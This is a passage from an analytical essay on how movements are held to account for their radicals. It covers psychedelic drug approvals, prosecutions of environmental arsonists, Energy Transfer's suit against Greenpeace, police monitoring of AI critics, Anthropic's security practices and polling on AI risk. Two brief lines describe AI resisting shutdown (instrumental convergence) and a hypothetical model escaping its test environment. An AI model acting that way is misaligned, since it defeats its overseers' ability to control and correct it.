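| Definium Therapeutics | DT120, a form of LSD, for anxiety and depression | Positive Phase 3 results; not yet at the application stage |

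The dates for Usona and Compass come from *Usona Files Psilocybin for Depression NDA as Race With Compass Tightens* (Psychedelic Alpha, 2026) and *COMP360 Psilocybin NDA Submitted to FDA for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Derman, 2026). On 20 November, *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?* (Parrish, 2026) still described the two as racing for the first approval of a classic psychedelic, a group that includes psilocybin and LSD but not MDMA.

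Compass has stronger evidence than Lykos had in some respects. Its application covers three trials with more than 1,000 participants, about five times as many as Lykos had in Phase 3, and its follow-up is better. *New 6-Month Data From Second Phase 3 Trial Confirms Rapid Effect* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that 39% of patients on the full dose had improved by at least a quarter on a standard depression scale at week six, and that the improvement lasted to week 26. That threshold is lenient, since depression trials usually count a patient as responding only when the score falls by half. Blinding is also still a problem, because people can tell when they have taken a strong dose of psilocybin.

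Other developers worried in 2024 that the panel's vote would hurt them. Within about two weeks, atai, Beckley Psytech, Compass and MindMed had all publicly explained how they designed their own trials, according to Psychedelic Alpha's *Psychedelic Bulletin 166*. They could distance themselves from Lykos on points a regulator could check, such as the role of therapy or the number of patients, without discussing whether MAPS was a cult.

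The government's treatment of the field since then shows little sign of lasting harm to them. In April 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up work on psychedelic medicines. The FDA then gave vouchers for faster review to Compass, Usona and the maker of methylone, a drug related to MDMA that is being developed for PTSD. Psychedelic Alpha had expected Resilient to get one and was surprised that it did not (*FDA Awards Priority Review Vouchers to Otsuka, Compass, and Usona*). In July the FDA published final guidance on psychedelic trials. RAPS's *FDA to consider 'innovative approaches' to psychedelic drug development* reports that senior FDA officials have since said they are open to "innovative approaches" in testing such drugs. Derman's *Q3 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that Definium's drug won a second "breakthrough" designation, which gives a developer more help from the agency.

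This goodwill does not prove that the field has regained scientists' trust. Trump has said that a text message from the podcaster Joe Rogan prompted his order, and political support can be brief. By late November the FDA had reportedly shelved the voucher scheme, so the psilocybin reviews may take longer than the companies hoped (Psychiatric Times' *Looking Forward At COMP360 Psilocybin* (2026)). No one can know how quickly investors and regulators would have moved if Lykos had not failed. Its failure may even have helped its rivals, who learned two years before they applied which weaknesses the FDA would not overlook.

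The decisions on MDMA and psilocybin will give some evidence about taint. If the FDA accepts psilocybin trials in which most patients could tell what they had taken, it will be harder to argue that unblinding alone justifies refusing MDMA again. The FDA could still cite the missing safety data. The sessions ended years ago, and a new owner can't recover the data unless someone audits the recordings.

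## How governments and courts hold movements answerable for their radicals

The FDA could refuse to approve Lykos's drug, but it had no power over people who only supported MAPS. Police, legislatures and courts have more power over a movement, and in the United States they have often used it in a similar way. Officials adopt a label that covers peaceful people as well as violent ones, then pass a law or open investigations under that label, which burden some people who have broken no law. This happened to American environmentalists between the 1980s and the 2000s.

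### The Earth Liberation Front and "ecoterrorism"

Ron Arnold, who campaigned for loggers, miners and ranchers against environmental rules, popularised the word "ecoterrorism" with a 1983 article in the magazine *Reason*, before the worst crimes took place. He later defined it as a crime committed to save nature. That definition covers trespassing in a forest to obstruct logging as well as arson.

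The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) fitted the word better than the tree-spikers of the 1980s had. Its guidelines told activists to damage the property of people who profit from harming nature, and to take care not to hurt anyone. Anyone who followed the guidelines could claim an attack in the ELF's name. ELF activists began burning buildings in the United States in 1996. On 19 October 1998 they set fires at the Vail ski resort in Colorado that destroyed a mountaintop restaurant, damaged ski lifts and caused about $12 million in damage. In an anonymous message they said they acted "on behalf of the lynx", because Vail was about to expand into forest where lynx might live.

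Local environmentalists, who had opposed the expansion in court, had to deny any part in the fire. The resort still opened the new slopes in January 2000. The FBI did not arrest its main suspects until December 2005. Prosecutors blamed about 20 people, most of them connected to a single cell in Oregon, for a series of arsons that killed no one but did more than $40 million of damage.

Opponents also tried to tie environmentalists to Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. After his arrest in 1996, ABC News reported that he had attended a conference in Montana where Earth First! activists were present. In 1997, Arnold published a book whose subtitle placed ecoterrorism in "the world of the Unabomber".

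The link between Kaczynski and Earth First! had some basis. Kaczynski read radical environmental publications, and he said he had killed Thomas Mosser, a public relations executive, because Mosser's firm had helped Exxon repair its image after an oil spill. The *Earth First! Journal* had printed that accusation against the firm, so the journal may have influenced his choice of victim. But it cannot explain why he became violent, because his first bomb exploded two years before Earth First! existed.

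### From a label to laws and investigations

In February 2002 James Jarboe, who ran the FBI's domestic terrorism section, told Congress that the ELF and the Animal Liberation Front, a similar network that attacked laboratories and fur farms, had committed more than 600 crimes since 1996. In May 2005 another senior FBI official, John Lewis, told a Senate committee that environmental and animal rights extremists were the country's leading domestic terrorism threat.

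That ranking depended on what the FBI counted. These networks had committed many crimes and destroyed a lot of property, but a single far-right bombing in Oklahoma City in 1995 had killed 168 people. Lewis acknowledged that most of the activists had avoided hurting anyone, but argued that some were becoming more dangerous. In 2003, bombs had exploded at two California companies with ties to an animal-testing firm.

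Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act the following year. The act makes it a federal crime to damage the property of an "animal enterprise", such as a farm, laboratory or zoo, or to use threats, vandalism or harassment to make its staff fear death or serious injury. It also protects businesses that deal with such an enterprise. Sentences rise with the economic loss, which can include lost profits, even if nobody gets hurt. Lawful boycotts and peaceful pickets are exempt.

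The act does not cover ski resorts, so prosecutors charged the ELF's arsonists under ordinary arson laws and asked for longer sentences, arguing that the fires were terrorism. In 2007 a federal judge agreed in the case of several defendants, and the longest sentence was 13 years.

In 2009 prosecutors used the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act against four Californians who had chanted and chalked slogans outside the homes of scientists who experimented on animals. A judge dismissed the case because the prosecutors had not specified what each defendant had done. Five other activists then sued to overturn the law, saying that fear of prosecution kept them from protesting lawfully. In 2014 a federal appeals court threw out their suit because it thought the government was unlikely to prosecute them for peaceful protest. The ruling is reassuring about what the act forbids, but it did nothing for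 activists who had already given up lawful protests out of caution.

Investigations also affected people whom nobody suspected of violence. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the FBI's work on Greenpeace, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and several peace groups. He found no evidence that agents had targeted them for their views, but he found that agents had opened some cases on weak grounds and kept some open too long. Agents had also classified some nonviolent civil disobedience under "acts of terrorism", which put the people under investigation on a watchlist.

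The government had already tried to punish Greenpeace itself for what its activists did. In 2002 activists boarded a ship off Miami that they believed was carrying illegally logged mahogany. They pleaded guilty, and in 2003 the Justice Department also indicted the organisation, under an 1872 law against boarding ships to lure away their sailors. A judge acquitted Greenpeace in 2004 without sending the case to the jury.

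### Whether mainstream groups suffered

The large environmental groups condemned the arsons, but in late 2001 Scott McInnis, a Colorado Republican, and several colleagues in Congress still wrote to leading groups asking them to disavow ecoterrorism publicly. As with PauseAI's statement, a reply could itself suggest a link between the groups and the radicals.

PETA was easier to criticise because it had given $1,500 to the ELF's press office in 2001. A donation is a much stronger tie than a shared concern for animals, and senators were right to ask about it. But it was not evidence against the Sierra Club, which had given nothing.

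There is little sign that supporters left the mainstream groups. The Sierra Club had roughly 600,000 members in the mid-1990s and more than 700,000 a decade later, and Americans gave more to environmental charities over that decade. Greenpeace's American branch did lose most of its supporters in the 1990s, but the decline began around 1991, years before the first ELF fires in the country. Lobbyists for the big groups also still won some important votes. In December 2005, two weeks after the FBI arrested the suspected arsonists, the Senate blocked a plan to drill for oil in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge.

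These figures do not rule out a smaller loss. President George W. Bush's policies alarmed many environmentalists, who may have donated more in response and so hidden the effect of the arsons. Gallup found that the share of Americans who took part in the environmental movement or sympathised with it fell from about 71% in 2000 to about 61% in 2010, though a recession and growing partisanship could explain the drop. A better test would compare how donations and membership changed after each arson in nearby areas and in similar places elsewhere. The records do show harm, mainly to people close to the radicals or to groups that used civil disobedience themselves, such as Greenpeace.

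### Energy Transfer against Greenpeace

In 2016 and 2017 thousands of people camped near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota to stop the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which the tribe feared would pollute its water. Most protested peacefully, but some trespassed, blocked construction or damaged equipment. Energy Transfer, the company behind the pipeline, sued Greenpeace in federal court in 2017 under a law written to fight organised crime. It also sued Earth First!, though a movement with no formal organisation was hard to sue. A judge dismissed the case in 2019, finding that the company had not shown a criminal enterprise. Energy Transfer then sued three Greenpeace organisations in a North Dakota state court.

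Energy Transfer sought to hold Greenpeace liable for both its own statements and the acts of protesters. The company argued that Greenpeace had defamed it, for example by saying that it had deliberately destroyed sacred sites, and had turned banks against the project. It also argued that Greenpeace was liable for the protesters' trespass and damage because Greenpeace had helped and conspired with them. According to the company, Greenpeace had paid for their training and supplied lockboxes, the devices that protesters use to chain themselves to machinery.

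American law limits when people can be held liable for violence by others in their movement. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), white merchants in Mississippi had sued over a civil rights boycott that some supporters had enforced with violence. The Supreme Court held that nobody is liable merely for belonging to a group in which other members were violent. The merchants had to show that the group itself had unlawful aims and that the defendant specifically intended to further them. Even then, they could recover only the losses caused by violence or other unlawful acts, not those caused by the peaceful boycott.

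A court can hold a group liable for helping radicals, but not merely for associating with them. Much of the dispute was about what kind of help Greenpeace had given and what it had intended. Someone who supplies a lockbox probably expects protesters to block a machine with it, but that does not show that the supplier wanted other protesters to set a machine on fire.

On 19 March 2025 the jury awarded Energy Transfer about $667 million. It found Greenpeace's American organisation liable on every claim, and the international organisation and an American fundraising arm liable on some. In October the judge, James Gion, cut the total to about $345 million, partly because the jury had compensated the company more than once for the same harm. In February 2026 he said he would enter judgment for the lower sum. Greenpeace said it would seek a new trial and, if that failed, appeal to the North Dakota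 Supreme Court.

Energy Transfer's lawyers said the case was about breaking the law, not free speech, and that people who lived near the camps had suffered for months. Greenpeace and the tribe both said that the tribe had led the protests, and Greenpeace said that only a handful of its staff had gone there. Greenpeace also argued that it could not get a fair trial in a county that the protests had disrupted and where many people had ties to the oil industry.

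Greenpeace calls the case a SLAPP, a "strategic lawsuit against public participation", which a company brings to exhaust its critics rather than recover a loss. In 2017 Kelcy Warren, who co-founded Energy Transfer, said money was not his primary objective and he wanted to send a message. His remark supports Greenpeace's view of his motive, but it doesn't make the claims false, since courts also award damages to deter unlawful acts. Greenpeace International has sued in Amsterdam under European rules against such lawsuits, hoping to recover its costs.

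The reduced award could still ruin Greenpeace's American organisation, which reported total assets of about $23 million at the end of 2024. Other groups may conclude that helping protesters is risky even if they forbid violence themselves. PauseAI's ban on illegal protest offers more legal protection than a ban on violence alone would, because many of Energy Transfer's claims concerned trespass and obstruction.

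### "Anti-tech extremism" in 2026

In May 2026, WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal and local police share intelligence. In one, New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that AI could lead to "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED did not find the term in the department's or the FBI's public guides to extremism, and thought it grouped together a wide range of ideologies.

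The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the city's police department had monitored social media posts against AI data centres. In late 2025, the department's intelligence centre told other agencies in a bulletin that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" the buildings. The Intercept published the bulletin and quoted Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer, as saying that it made legitimate local concerns look like "a breeding ground for something more sinister".

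Police need to look for threats, but criticism of data centres is a poor guide to who will attack one. A few months after the bulletin, a man shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. As Abrams (2026) pointed out in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, many of the councillor's constituents had loudly opposed the project and only one had turned to violence. If a million people criticise data centres online and ten of them are planning an attack, police who monitor these critics will watch 99,999 harmless people for each person planning an attack.

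Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026), as reposted by ZNetwork, objects to the "extremist" label, arguing that once officials can place critics in a dangerous category, they no longer have to ask whether the critics' complaints are valid. It also notes that US intelligence bulletins name "environmental extremists" as possible threats to data centres, so officials are applying an old label to a new dispute.

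Extremism researchers have mostly made more careful distinctions. In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), Jordyn Abrams of George Washington University divides violent anti-technology extremism into two kinds. Some extremists mainly want to destroy a technology such as AI, or the whole industrial system. Others belong to an existing movement and borrow complaints about technology. The attackers of a San Diego mosque seem to fit the second kind. According to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence*, they called themselves ecofascists and gave "AI slop" as one of their motives.

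Mauro Lubrano, whom reporters consulted after the attack on Altman's home, traces much of such violence to the belief that technology is an existential threat. But in *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) warned governments not to treat legitimate worries about technology as a security problem. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls PauseAI and Stop AI expressions of "genuine public concern, not extremism". By contrast, HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* includes the Zizians in its history of anti-technology extremism.

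| Source | Who or what it discusses | Violence and advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| New York bureau, in WIRED | Mass protests, unrest and violent extremists | Runs them together: protest appears as a stage on the way to violence |
| Philadelphia police, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | Violent extremists and online critics of data centres | Blurred: police monitored lawful criticism |
| GNET | Violent opponents of technology, and other extremists who borrow their complaints | Mostly separate, though fearful talk counts as a risk |
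| Lubrano | Attacks on data centres and on Altman's home | Separate |
| Lowy Institute | Violent groups, lawful radicals, PauseAI and Stop AI | Separate |
| HSToday | Eco-extremists, data-centre threats, the Zizians and the attacks on Altman | Concerned mainly with violence |

The Zizians fit this category badly. Kaczynski and his successors see technology as a single system that people must dismantle, whereas LaSota, like most AI risk researchers, set out to make AI safe. Officials would therefore learn little about either group by classifying them together.

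Abrams does see a danger in frightening talk. She cites research that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. This partly supports Weiss-Blatt's argument that warnings of extinction radicalise people, but the survey association could also arise because people who distrust institutions are more afraid of technology and more willing to excuse violence. In another article, Abrams asked people to discuss AI on the basis of "facts and not fear", which would restrain careless advocates but not someone who honestly thinks the facts are frightening.

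The AI industry may also contribute to the fear. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada criticised people who promote AI as both inevitable and disruptive, because this can make others desperate. Police who watch only AI's critics would miss that influence.

### The report about Anthropic

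Companies can watch activists as well. On 9 September 2026 the progressive news site Common Dreams ran an article about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, under the headline *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. The article drew on a report by Boguslaw published the same day in *The American Prospect*, a liberal magazine. That report relied on a podcast, a job advertisement and earlier stories in two newspapers.

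On the podcast, recorded in 2025, Keon Ellison, the manager of Anthropic's security operations centre, described a warning from Samdesk, a firm that sells risk alerts. Protest organisers in a city an Anthropic executive was visiting had moved their start time forward. The warning arrived about an hour ahead, and the security team took the executive into a hotel by a service entrance. Another Anthropic security manager said he wanted "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management".

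In August 2026, Anthropic advertised for an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" global threats. It listed activism as one of those threats, along with terrorism, crime and attacks by foreign states.

The rest of the evidence concerns threats rather than protest. Around the end of August, *The San Francisco Standard* reported that Anthropic had told San Francisco police about a user who wrote to Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's head, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic did not give the police the messages, citing its policy. Police did not arrest him, and he told the newspaper that he had been joking.

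This evidence shows that Anthropic follows protests near its executives, plans to investigate activism and reports some users to the police. It is weaker evidence for a single system designed to track dissenters, because the advertisement covers many threats besides activism and the protest alert came from an outside firm's service. Neither article quotes Anthropic's staff using the term "pre-crime", which comes from a science fiction story in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

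Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. Boguslaw instead quotes a July statement to *The Wall Street Journal*, in which the company said it used a "person-of-interest process" to monitor worrying people and notice early when someone was becoming more dangerous. The newspaper found that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police.

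Anthropic had reason to worry about its staff's safety. On 15 April, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed", according to records that The Wall Street Journal saw. He said he had come to warn someone. But the incident does not explain why a job advertisement should list activism, which is mostly lawful, alongside terrorism. Nor did Anthropic say, in its statement about persons of interest, whether peaceful protesters could become one.

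Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic's decision to report its user, since the company could be liable if it kept quiet and someone died. He expected that as the public came to hate AI companies, the companies would report more people, including some whom the police should not be investigating. Because Anthropic withheld the messages, the police had to rely on its judgement of how serious the threat was.

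New laws could increase the penalties for protesters and the groups that help them. Boguslaw notes that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, has urged the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that water and electricity already have. After the Standing Rock protests, several states increased the penalties for trespassing at critical infrastructure sites. Under a 2017 Oklahoma law, an organisation that conspires with trespassers can face a fine ten times as large as theirs. A federal designation for AI would not change those state laws by itself, but state legislators could add data centres to the list of protected sites. A campaign group that helped plan a sit-in at a data centre might then be fined far more than the participants.

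## What association has cost AI risk research in credibility and policy influence

The fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, has cost AI risk research more money than any other scandal, though it involved no violence. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of defrauding its customers. He had been one of the biggest donors in effective altruism (EA), and said he had set out to get rich so that he could give the money away.

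The damage from FTX is easier to study than the damage from the Zizians, because researchers surveyed people about EA before and after FTX collapsed. AI scientists, the public and policymakers trust or distrust AI risk research for different reasons, so a scandal may hurt it with one audience and hardly affect the others.

### FTX and effective altruism

Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had committed about $160 million, part of it for work on AI safety. The fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients also returned money they had received. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several EA organisations, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million. These sums do not measure lost credibility, because an honest donor's bankruptcy would have left much the same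 gap.

Few members of the public connected EA with the fraud. In one survey described in *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, only 13 of the 233 people who had heard of EA mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had come across it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* suggests that most Americans had never heard of EA, so the fraud could not lower their opinion of it. When researchers checked whether people really knew the term, awareness was about 3%, or 1% on a stricter test, and it did not rise dramatically between May 2022 and October 2023.

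EA's own members noticed much more. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in EA, found a small but statistically significant fall in satisfaction with the EA community. About half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's central organisations, their leaders and the community's norms. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reports that satisfaction was lower still a year later, at 6.77 out of 10 compared with 6.99 just after the collapse. The real fall may have been larger, since people who had left by then were less likely to answer.

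Some journalists, donors and people who work in AI began to distance themselves from effective altruism (EA). Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told WIRED in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in EA, and had joined Anthropic that year. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, saying it wanted to work with more donors.

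FTX was one reason to avoid the EA label, and turmoil at OpenAI was another. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included two members with ties to EA, dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within five days. Many in the industry blamed EA, although the board had said only that Altman was not consistently candid with it. Nobody has separated the effect of this episode from that of the FTX fraud.

Critics can use such denials as further evidence. *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) describes several layers of denial, from people who took Bankman-Fried's money but say they are not effective altruists to core rationalists who call themselves "rationalist adjacent". Some of these people probably are being evasive. But if critics treat both admissions and denials as proof of a tie, nobody can show that they had none. EA has no membership list, so a person who once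 attended a conference can honestly be unsure whether they belonged.

The accusation in Gyges's title concerns private lives, but the essay also includes some direct testimony about credibility. It quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as Roon, who repeated the accusation when asked why executives rarely debate Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in public. Roon thought the two men and their circle did not realize how hard they had made it to take them seriously, but in the next post called Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century". At least one insider therefore respects Yudkowsky's ideas despite thinking badly of the company he keeps.

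### What AI scientists think

FTX's collapse does not appear to have discredited concern about extinction among AI scientists, since their median estimate of the risk did not fall. In the summer of 2022, before the collapse, and again in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the second survey, which had 2,778 respondents. In both years the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%.

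The comparison is rough because ChatGPT came out within weeks of FTX's bankruptcy and may have raised estimates that the scandal would otherwise have lowered. Also, only about 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part. But prominent scientists were also becoming more willing to speak out. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, signed the same one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI as Altman and Dario Amodei. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had received money from FTX.

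Some experts who take catastrophic AI risks seriously may have ignored Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's work because of who wrote it. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. That idea is central to Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's work. But specialists overlook most of what people write outside their own field, which could also explain why so few had heard of it.

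Citation records could help to separate these two explanations. The Future Fund published its grants, and the exact date of the collapse is known. Economists could compare citations to earlier papers by its grantees with citations to similar papers by other authors, as Azoulay and colleagues did for papers close to a retraction. A drop only for the grantees would suggest that the association had hurt them, while a drop for everyone who wrote about extinction would suggest that scientists had lost interest in the subject itself.

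### The argument from lineage

A different charge against AI safety concerns the movements it grew out of. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of current AI systems, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement, made it in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect AI to transform the world suddenly, cosmists want intelligence to spread through space, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

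Gebru and Torres begin with eugenicists such as Julian Huxley, who called for humanity to transcend itself. Transhumanists kept that aim but replaced selective breeding with technology. Later movements formed among overlapping groups of people who read the same forums, and their members helped fund or found the companies that now want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most things people can. Gebru and Torres conclude that the race to build AGI continues the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence, and that talk of both utopia and extinction distracts from harm to workers and minorities today.

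Much of the history is accurate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote on the Extropians' email list, where Bostrom sent the racist message he apologised for in 2023. Gyges also says that Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, to the investor Peter Thiel. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

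The inference from shared history to shared values is weaker. James Hughes, the transhumanist sociologist, and Eli Sennesh replied in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023) that the label hides the left-wing and egalitarian strands of these movements. Brennan also objected in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that it groups people who disagree about nearly everything that matters. The label covers both investors who want AGI as soon as possible and protesters who want governments to forbid it. Gebru and Torres can answer that both camps expect AGI to be enormously powerful, but anyone frightened by AGI expects that too.

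Fear of intelligent machines also has other sources, some of them decades older than the Extropians. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines "to take control", and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 of machines that pursue a badly chosen purpose too well. Hinton came to the subject after a career building neural networks.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on the historical link between transhumanism and eugenics. They argue that nobody can test AGI adequately because, unlike a bridge or a drug, it has no defined use to test it against, and they want researchers to build narrower systems instead. PauseAI could accept nearly all of this.

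### What an idea's origin can show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. Whether a method works doesn't depend on what its inventor believed. R. A. Fisher was a committed eugenicist, and he developed many of the statistical methods that scientists now use every day, including in studies of racial discrimination.

The origin of a claim matters more when the audience cannot check it. If a laboratory reports that a model broke out of its test environment, others can inspect the logs or repeat the test, so it hardly matters who ran it. But nobody can check an estimate that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone in this way. Readers have to trust the estimator's judgement, and may reasonably ask what that person has got wrong before, who pays them and whose interests they tend to overlook.

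People whose views have a shared origin also tend to make similar errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. If *n* people each make an estimate, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent people. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 5 people. If 100 rationalists learned about AI from the same essays, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 100 independent people. The same is true of 100 engineers who work for AI companies and all hope the technology is safe.

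### The charge of an organised lobby

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Sriram Krishnan then described an "AI safety industrial complex" that wanted to use its influence in California to set national law. Krishnan said that EA and the AI safety lobby had traditionally allied with the left and were angry about losing influence and credibility.

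There was an organised effort to influence policy. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy funded fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Paying for expert advisers is ordinary in Washington, but an official who met several of these fellows might not have realised they shared a funder.

The evidence for regulatory capture is mixed. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back California's SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That counts against the claim that it wanted rules only rich companies could afford. But Dario Amodei has also called for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China develop rival models, and these would benefit Anthropic whether or not they made anyone safer. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", also has an interest, as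 a partner in a firm that has invested in it.

Krishnan's remark about lost credibility is one of the few statements on the subject by a senior official, but he is an unreliable source. He had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that opposes most AI regulation, and by saying his opponents had lost credibility he was also trying to reduce it. He linked them with the left but not with violence, although the Zizians had been in the news since January. He blamed "doomers" for violence only six months later, after the attack on Altman's home.

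### Polls before and after the attack on Altman's home

If the attack of April 2026 had discredited worry about AI, fewer people should have called for regulation afterwards. The best test is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares answers to the same questions from mostly the same people before and after the attack. Pollsters interviewed 1,241 American adults twice, first in February and March and then in June and July.

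Other pollsters used separate samples. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out 11 days before the attack, and the pollsters repeated one of its questions in September for a second release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks one question from 2021 onwards. Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a February figure on the pace of AI. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a similar question from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September.

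| View of AI | Before the attack | After the attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate it | 65% | 68% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| It will affect the country negatively | 42% | 39% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Opposed to new data centres nearby | 49% | 61% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| It will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% | 53% | Quinnipiac University Poll in March, Quinnipiac University Poll in September |
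| More concerned than excited | 50% (2025) | 52% | Pew Research Center |
| It is developing too quickly | 63% | 64% | Pew Research Center, then Labow |

Only the rise in opposition to local data centres is clearly more than chance. Among people Annenberg interviewed twice, the share who wanted more regulation rose by 3.4 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 7.1, so a large loss of support for regulation is very unlikely. Opposition to data centres still grew after both the attack on Altman and the shooting at an Indianapolis councillor's home.

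These polls cannot rule out a small or short-lived effect. The attack might have lowered support for a few weeks, or news about AI might have offset the drop. In a poll closer to the event, YouGov (2026) found a month after the attack that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) put the figure at 65%, using a slightly different question. Neither result suggests a backlash in favour of the AI companies.

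The pollsters also asked about AI rather than the people who warn about it. A voter can want strict rules and still think PauseAI is full of cranks. To measure opinions of safety groups, pollsters would have to ask how much people trust each group by name, and ask again after each scandal. As with EA, this would be difficult for most groups because few people could say who they are.

Americans' fear of extinction from AI has grown since the scandals began. In April 2023, 46% told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In September 2026, 63% feared that it could end humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

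Almost all of this growth was among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals after 2023 and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Guilt by association might have kept concern from growing among conservatives, but the position of their party's leaders is a simpler explanation. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted any slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Even so, 54% of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly, and the share of Republicans in Annenberg's survey who wanted more regulation rose from 53% to 58%.

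Voters' concern about extinction from AI is also shallow. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken soon after the attack. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A legislator who ignores the risk will probably lose few votes over it.

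### The policy record

AI safety advocates won their first major policies after FTX collapsed. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute the next month, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Officials probably would not have adopted so many of the movement's ideas within 18 months of the collapse if the fraud had made them unwilling to associate with the movement.

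The setbacks came later. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety's political arm had co-sponsored it, and opponents pointed to its backers' ties to EA. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British and American AI safety institutes both soon dropped "safety" from their names.

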